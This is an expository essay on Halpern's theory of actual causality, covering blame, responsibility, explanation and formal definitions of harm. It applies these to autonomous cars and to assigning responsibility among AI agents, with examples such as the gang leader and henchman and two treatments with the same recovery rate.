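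The amount of damages can depend on whether they are assessed before or after the harm occurs. Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises the chance that his neighbour Glenn catches a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once Glenn has a cold, there is a 2/3 chance that he would have caught it anyway, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

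An agent can also be to blame for an outcome it didn't cause. In an example from Halpern's 2015 paper, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 kg is enough, the two acts together are a cause and each company is part of it. If it takes 80 kg, A's pollution is enough on its own but B's isn't, and under the modified definition only A is a cause and B isn't part of one. Under the older definitions, B is a cause if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kg, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100 kg.

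Halpern was unsure of the right answer here, since the law would typically want to call B a contributing cause. He suggested using blame instead. Suppose B thought A was equally likely to dump 50 kg or 100 kg. In the first case, B's 60 kg would make the difference, so its degree of responsibility would be 1, and in the second it would be 0. B's degree of blame is therefore 1/2, even though its pollution played no part in killing the fish.

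Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of both measures. They say that Truman was in part responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging the morality of his decision also requires looking at what else he could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add what was missing. Their epistemic state includes a utility function on outcomes as well as a probability over causal models. Blameworthiness for choosing action a over an alternative a′ starts from how much a raised the probability of the outcome, by the agent's own lights:

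max(0, Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a′]φ)).

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an agent's action with each alternative to get a degree of blameworthiness for the outcome. They reduce this number if the alternative would have been costly, and then take the highest value over all the alternatives. They define intention separately: roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his action not affected it. They see blameworthiness, intention and actual causality as the key ingredients of moral responsibility.

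Blameworthiness and degree of blame can differ. If two people independently fire fatal shots at the same moment, each certain that the other will fire, each has degree of blame 1/2. But neither shot raises the probability of death, so each person's blameworthiness is 0.

### The gang leader and his henchman

Rosenberg and Glymour built their main moral objection on a case like this, with one difference. A gang leader orders a henchman to join him in killing an enemy. They shoot at the same time, and either shot would have been enough. Let GS stand for "the gang leader shoots", HS for "the henchman shoots" and ED for "the enemy dies". The henchman shoots exactly if the leader does:

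- HS = GS
- ED = GS ∨ HS

If we set GS to 0, the henchman doesn't shoot either and the enemy lives, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. If we set HS to 0, the leader still shoots and the enemy still dies, whether or not we hold GS at 1, so the henchman's shot is not a cause. AC3 rules out the conjunction of the two shots as a cause because changing the leader's shot alone is enough to save the enemy. The henchman's shot is therefore not part of any cause, and his degree of responsibility is 0.

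The original definition counts the henchman's shot as a cause because it allows us to suppose that the leader doesn't shoot while the henchman still decides for himself. Under that supposition, the enemy dies if the henchman shoots and lives if he doesn't. The second clause also holds, since the henchman's shot is enough to kill. Because we changed one other variable, the shot's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

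If the henchman had decided independently to shoot, the modified definition would also have made his shot part of a cause. His shot is excluded because he was obeying an order. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result" and ask what a court in The Hague should do with subordinates who are sure to obey orders. The problem remains if the henchman obeys only with some probability. When he obeys, his shot is not a cause, for the same reason, and when he disobeys, he does not shoot. The probability that his shot caused the death is therefore 0.

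Halpern told the reviewers that he accepted the result for this structure. The reviewers agree that it suits machines. If one component is stuck at 1 and forces a second component to 1, an engineer should replace the first. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, analyse equivalent equations without a story and again find that the follower is not part of a cause. Beckers sides with the reviewers. His *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) treats the gang as a counterexample to the modified definition. His *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) uses it again to argue for a rival definition, which is based on sets of events sufficient for the outcome and counts the follower as a cause.

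A more detailed model can make the henchman's shot part of a cause. It adds a variable LH for "the leader's bullet hits", with LH = GS and ED = LH ∨ HS. If the leader pulls the trigger and his gun jams, LH is 0, but the henchman still shoots and the enemy dies. If the henchman also holds his fire, the enemy lives. So LH = 1 ∧ HS = 1 is a cause, and it is minimal because changing either event alone does not prevent the death. The henchman's shot now has degree of responsibility 1/2, while the leader's decision to shoot is still a but-for cause with degree 1. The new model is a conservative extension of the old one, and a jammed gun is an easy intervention to understand.

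Adding a variable for how the death came about makes the henchman's role larger still. Let LA mean that the leader's shot alone kills, with LA = GS ∧ ¬HS and ED = LA ∨ HS. Both men shot, so the actual value of LA is 0. If we hold LA at 0 and set HS to 0, the enemy lives, so the henchman's shot is a cause by itself.

The reviewers also say that the henchman is blameless by the measure of blame, which is right if he is certain that the leader's shot will kill. If he thinks there is a 1/10 chance that the leader's shot will miss, his own shot is a but-for cause in the case where it does. His degree of blame is then 1/10, which is still very little for a willing killer.

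I therefore think the objection counts less against the definition than it seems to, and more against using the definition in court.

The three-variable model leaves out the leader's bullet, and a prosecutor could fairly object to that. But the definition doesn't require the bullet to be included, and a modeller who omits it, as the reviewers did, clears the henchman completely.

### Explanation

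Responsibility and blame concern the person who acted. Explanation, the subject of the book's seventh chapter, concerns the person who wants to know why something happened, and it depends on what that person already knows. Let K now be the set of contexts that this person considers possible. Then X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if three conditions hold:

- EX1. In every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, at least one event in X = x is part of a cause of φ. Also, in every context in K, setting X to x makes φ true.
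- EX2. X is minimal. No strict subset of X, with the same values, satisfies EX1.
- EX3. X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

Suppose that lightning always starts a forest fire, but a dropped match does so only if the ground is dry. If D means "the ground is dry", then FF = L ∨ (MD ∧ D). In fact the ground was dry, someone dropped a match, and there was no lightning, so the match and the dry ground are both but-for causes of the fire. The match alone is an explanation for someone who knows that the ground was dry. For someone who doesn't know this, the match alone fails EX1, because a match dropped on wet ground would not start a fire. An explanation for that person must include both the match and the dry ground.

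If the camper who dropped the match remembers doing so, the match satisfies all three conditions for her, but she learns nothing from it. Halpern therefore calls an explanation nontrivial only if K also contains a context where φ is true and X = x is false. The match doesn't meet this requirement for the camper, since she dropped it in every context she considers possible. If she doesn't know whether the ground was dry, the dry ground does meet it, because she considers it possible that lightning struck wet ground.

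EX1 is hard to satisfy, and people often accept explanations that only probably satisfy it. The goodness of a partial explanation X = x of φ is a pair of probabilities (α, β). α is the probability that some event in X = x is part of a cause of φ, given that X = x and φ are both true. β is the probability that setting X to x makes φ true. Suppose someone knows nothing about the lightning, the match or the ground and considers all eight combinations equally likely. Three combinations include both a match and a fire, and the match is part of a cause in two of these, so α is 2/3. Dropping a match would result in a fire in six of the eight, so β is 3/4.

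Explanatory power is how strongly an explanation would have led someone to expect the outcome beforehand. A more probable explanation can have less explanatory power. Dry ground may be very likely in August, but knowing about it gives little reason to expect a fire, while a dropped match is unlikely but gives a good reason to expect one. Halpern's general definition of explanation also covers people who are unsure of the equations, so an explanation can include a causal fact, such as that lightning starts fires.

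Chockler and Halpern apply the definition to image classifiers by treating each pixel as a variable and the label as the outcome. The pixels of a cat's ears and nose can explain the label "cat", and so can those of its tail and hind paws. Mothilal and colleagues (2021) required part of each explanation to be a complete cause by itself. Chockler and Halpern show that this would rule out explanations like these and leave only the conjunction of all of them. The label "no tumour" is harder to explain, because tumours are so rare that a single irrelevant pixel can score high on both α and β. Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1, so that an explanation has to cover all the likely sites. They report that no existing tool could explain an absence, because the tools start by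 ranking pixels and a tumour could be anywhere. Exact explanations are also too hard to compute, so practical tools approximate them. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes one such tool, ReX, which is based on the theory of actual causality. ReX needs no access to a classifier's inner workings, and it produced the smallest explanations of the tools tested in the paper.

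## How work on AI harm and accountability uses the book

Halpern ended *Actual Causality* with a chapter on applications, which includes a short section on accountability. Researchers have since used his definition of cause to define harm by automated systems and to assign responsibility when a group of AI agents fails. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Sander Beckers calls the HP definitions "by far the most influential accounts of causation". He also gives a reason, not based on examples, to prefer the modified version. Lawyers and philosophers often describe a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Beckers combines six definitions of "sufficient" with two of "necessary" to get twelve definitions of cause, and proves that one of them is equivalent to the modified HP definition. None of the twelve is equivalent to either of the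 two older versions.

Beckers thinks another of the twelve definitions handles Halpern and Pearl's own examples better than Halpern's does. Even so, he used Halpern's definition a year later when he worked with Halpern and Hana Chockler on a definition of harm.

### Harm and strict harm

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act refers to harm more than 25 times without formally defining it. Philosophers have mostly defined harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been without the act in question. This is a but-for test, so it fails in cases of preemption. It also implies that Batman harms Robin if he considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but then keeps them.

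Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add three things to a causal model: a variable O for the outcome, a utility u(o) for each outcome, and a default utility d, the level of well-being against which they judge the outcome. They also make causation contrastive. X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′ if AC2 holds with x′ as the alternative setting and o′ as the result, and the other conditions hold as before. Then X = x harms a person if some x′ and o′ satisfy two conditions:

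- H1. u(o) < d. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2. X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The harm is strict if a third condition also holds:

- H3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened if X had been x′ and nothing had been held fixed.

Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to have none. H1 therefore fails, and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be different and Batman would have harmed him.

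The main example is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the system doesn't alert Bob, the driver, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, but less badly than if his car had hit the stationary one. Hitting the fence has utility 0.5, hitting the stationary car has utility 0, and escaping unhurt has utility 1, which is also the default utility.

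Let C stand for "a stationary car is ahead", F for "the system steers into the fence", FH for "the car hits the fence" and CH for "the car hits the stationary car". The equations are:

- F = C
- FH = F
- CH = C ∧ ¬FH

O is 0.5 if FH is 1, 0 if only CH is 1, and 1 if both are 0. The car hit the fence, so O = 0.5 and H1 holds. For H2, we hold CH at its actual value of 0 and set F to 0. The car then hits nothing and O = 1, so steering into the fence, rather than doing nothing, caused Bob to be injured rather than unhurt. But if we set F to 0 and hold nothing fixed, the car hits the stationary car and O = 0, which is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails. The system harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

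Bob replies that he could have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. To represent this, we give F a third value, 2, for alerting Bob. If he is right about his driving, setting F to 2 makes O = 1 without holding anything fixed. All three conditions then hold, and the system strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but their definition narrows it to whether the system could have alerted Bob and what he would have done in 8 seconds.

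### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which has an expanded version from May 2026, measure the harm that X = x causes by

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

The measure is the largest value over all the contrasts x′ and o′ for which X = x is a cause. The minimum excludes losses that nobody could have avoided. If a waiter can expect $20 but Alice has only $5 in her wallet, a tip of $1 harms him by the value of $4, not $19.

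For Bob, the contrast is being unhurt, so the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. Beckers and colleagues leave H3 out of the formula because it rarely matters, but it matters here. Suppose the system had done nothing and Bob had hit the stationary car. The best contrast would then be hitting the fence, and the harm would be min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5. Both harms are 0.5, so with only these two options, the formula gives no reason to prefer the fence to a much worse crash. A version that counts only strict harm, which they mention as a possibility, gives 0 for the fence and 0.5 for doing nothing.

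If the context is uncertain, one can weight the harm in each context by its probability. Beckers and colleagues doubt that this always matches what people want. They imagine driverless cars that have a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A quick trip has utility 1, a slower one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. The expected utility is about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, yet most people would want the faster car. They can reproduce this preference with a weighting function that treats the tiny probabilities as 0. That may describe how drivers think, but a manufacturer that adopted it would ignore deaths it could prevent. Beckers and colleagues accept that a policymaker can't simply copy people's weights.

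The choice of default also needs care. In another of their examples, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. They take the default to be that everyone stays in their current state of health, and conclude that leaving him alone harms nobody. But without the organs the patients will die, which is worse than their current state, and a transplant would save them, so by the definition leaving him alone harms all five. The definition gives the intended answer only if the patients' default is the death they already face.

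### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm against a default action, where the Halpern group uses a default utility. An action's harm is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, counting only the cases where they would have been better off. An agent maximises U − λh, where U is expected utility, h is this harm and λ is how strongly the agent wants to avoid harm.

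Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Each treatment therefore has a recovery rate of 80%, but they say doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never harms anyone.

Their measure agrees when the default action is no treatment. Anyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died untreated, so that treatment's harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so it harms 10% of all patients.

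Beckers and colleagues compare each option with all the others and take being cured as the default. When Treatment 2 kills a patient, it preempts the disease, much as Suzy's rock preempts Billy's, so it causes the death even if the disease would have been fatal. Treatment 2 therefore harms 20% of patients. When Treatment 1 fails, it doesn't interfere with the disease, so it causes a death only if Treatment 2 would have saved the patient. If the treatments' effects are independent, this happens in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases.

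By the same reasoning, leaving patients untreated harms 46% of them, because half die and at least one treatment would have saved 92% of those who die.

| Option | Recover | Harmed, Richens and colleagues | Harmed, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object to the zero for no treatment because it would make doing nothing preferable to Treatment 2. That would follow if doctors only minimised harm, but under the rule that Richens and colleagues propose, no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so doing nothing is preferable only if λ is greater than 3. On the other hand, it is odd to say that a doctor harmed 16% of her patients by giving them the treatment that doctors prefer, when many people would say that she failed to save them.

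### Whether the definition is too permissive

Richens and colleagues similarly complain that the Halpern group's definition in general is "too permissive". In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire and let the officer attempt the rescue, neither fires and the soldier lives. Under the definition, the officer's decision is therefore a cause of the death and harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

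Strict harm doesn't help, because H3 excludes only alternatives that would have been worse, and here the alternative is equally bad. The example is hard to dismiss because the same kind of supposition, holding fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, shows that Suzy broke the bottle. Anyone who wants to clear the officer needs a reason to allow one supposition and forbid the other, and the definition of harm doesn't provide that reason.

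In another of their examples, Alice may keep her golf clubs or give them to Bob, and Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility after being robbed. But then Alice also counts as harming him by keeping her clubs, although she owed him nothing. A default action can reflect the different obligations of Alice and Eve, but a default utility can't, because it belongs to the person affected.

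Measuring harm against a default action can also miss harms. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, there was no harm by this measure. Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question. If the question is whether the drug harmed the patient, the default is to give no drug, whatever the guidelines recommend.

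Beckers and colleagues also criticise Richens and colleagues for relying on but-for causation. Richens and colleagues can handle preemption with a second measure, which follows only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. They use it for a thief who takes $1 from Bob just before a better thief would have taken $2. They don't use it for someone who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture, although the equations are the same, because the shot is meant to prevent something worse. Beckers and colleagues answer that a modeller can adjust the result by choosing the paths. The criticism is fair, but their own definition gives the modeller similar freedom in choosing the default utility.

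A more recent criticism concerns comparisons among several treatments. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6). Without treatment, 1/6 of patients get outcome 1 and the rest get outcome 4. Strong antibiotics give half of them outcome 2 and half outcome 5, while weak antibiotics give 5/6 of them outcome 3 and the rest outcome 6. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half the patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever the next treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms can therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, which harm more patients than they help compared with no treatment.

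Sawant and Stensrud would use expected utility instead, which is 3.5 for all three options. Their example is a problem for a rule that counts patients and changes the baseline at each step. The measure that Richens and colleagues propose accounts for how much each patient loses, and with one fixed default it can't produce such a cycle.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts these ideas to predict what an AI agent will do. It defines a "causal harm gap" using the agent's internal model of the world. The gap measures how a decision would have turned out in cases where a baseline decision was harmless.

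### Assigning responsibility among AI agents

A definition of harm applies to one action at a time. When several AI agents and people contribute to an accident, an investigator also needs to know how much each contributed. *Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) describes a system for working this out. Each agent or human supervisor signs every message it sends and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals the messages in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, the operator specifies the outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker, and the system traces back through the messages that led to it.

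Audita's variables record only whether each message was sent, so it first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. This step serves the same purpose as the variables for whose rock hit in the story of Suzy and Billy. Audita also includes variables for messages that someone should have sent but didn't, such as an order to halt.

Audita then applies the modified HP definition and gives each party a degree of responsibility, using the book's version of the Chockler–Halpern measure. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause and reports only causes whose removal lowers the risk. The final verdict covers whether each party had a duty and breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. A party is culpable only if it breached a duty and was part of a cause.

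Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems from the public GSM8K dataset. They scored each method by how far its degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.170 with access to the correct answers and 0.159 without it. The best competing method, which averages each agent's contribution over different groupings of agents, had an error of 0.223.

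These results support the causal definition less strongly than they seem to. Du and Chen computed the correct degrees from the Chockler–Halpern measure and the agents' duties, so a method built on both had an advantage. Without the check on duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408, well above the best rival's. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

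They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents with structures drawn from 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on the five main types of incident, which include overdetermination, preemption and omission. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it never assigned blame, while the language-model judges always did, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The judges used Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, so a current model might do better. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the judges.

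Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: the agents can be rerun exactly, they influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody has stolen a signing key. All the evidence comes from simulations. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed some responsibility (0.157 on their scale) but never assigned too much. Computing time doubles with each extra candidate cause, and Audita can handle about eight candidates in one second.

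The gang leader and henchman problem can also recur here. If one agent always copies a planning agent's harmful command, and either command would cause the accident on its own, Audita could clear the copying agent of the outcome even if that agent breached a duty by obeying.

### Finding every cause

The degree of responsibility depends on the smallest cause and witness that involve an event, so a program that misses some causes may get the degree wrong. Earlier programs either found a single smallest cause or were not guaranteed to find every cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, November 2026) presents TrAC, the first procedure that provably finds every actual cause under the modified definition and nothing else.

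TrAC works backwards from the outcome. In the rock-throwing model, it starts with the case where the bottle doesn't shatter and uses the equations to find which values of the other variables would allow this. It then builds sets of variables to test by repeatedly keeping a variable or replacing it with its direct causes. Starting from the shattering, it reaches the set containing "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", and then the set containing "Suzy throws" and "Billy's rock hits". It tries every way of dividing each set into a candidate cause and variables to hold fixed. When it holds fixed that Billy's rock missed, it finds that Suzy's throw and her rock's hitting the bottle are each causes. Finally, it removes any candidate that contains a smaller one.

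Woydt and colleagues compared TrAC's running time with that of earlier programs on random models of 3 to 15 variables, each with two possible values, and found TrAC practical for models of up to 15 variables. In the worst case, the number of checks grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that can affect the outcome, so 14 such variables would require about 4.8 million checks. TrAC can skip many of them, but a model of a large system would still take too long to analyze unless its structure were simple.

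Both systems need a causal model that the parties trust. TrAC takes the model's equations as given, and Woydt and colleagues treat finding them as a separate problem. Audita gets part of its model from the agents, because an agent that lists a message as a reason for acting makes a causal claim about itself. It gets the rest by rerunning the incident, which works for software whose weights and random seeds are fixed. If a commercial model can give different answers to the same input, repeated runs provide only statistical evidence. Nobody can rerun an accident that injured a worker, so investigators would need a simulator of the factory that the manufacturer, the operator and the insurer all accept.
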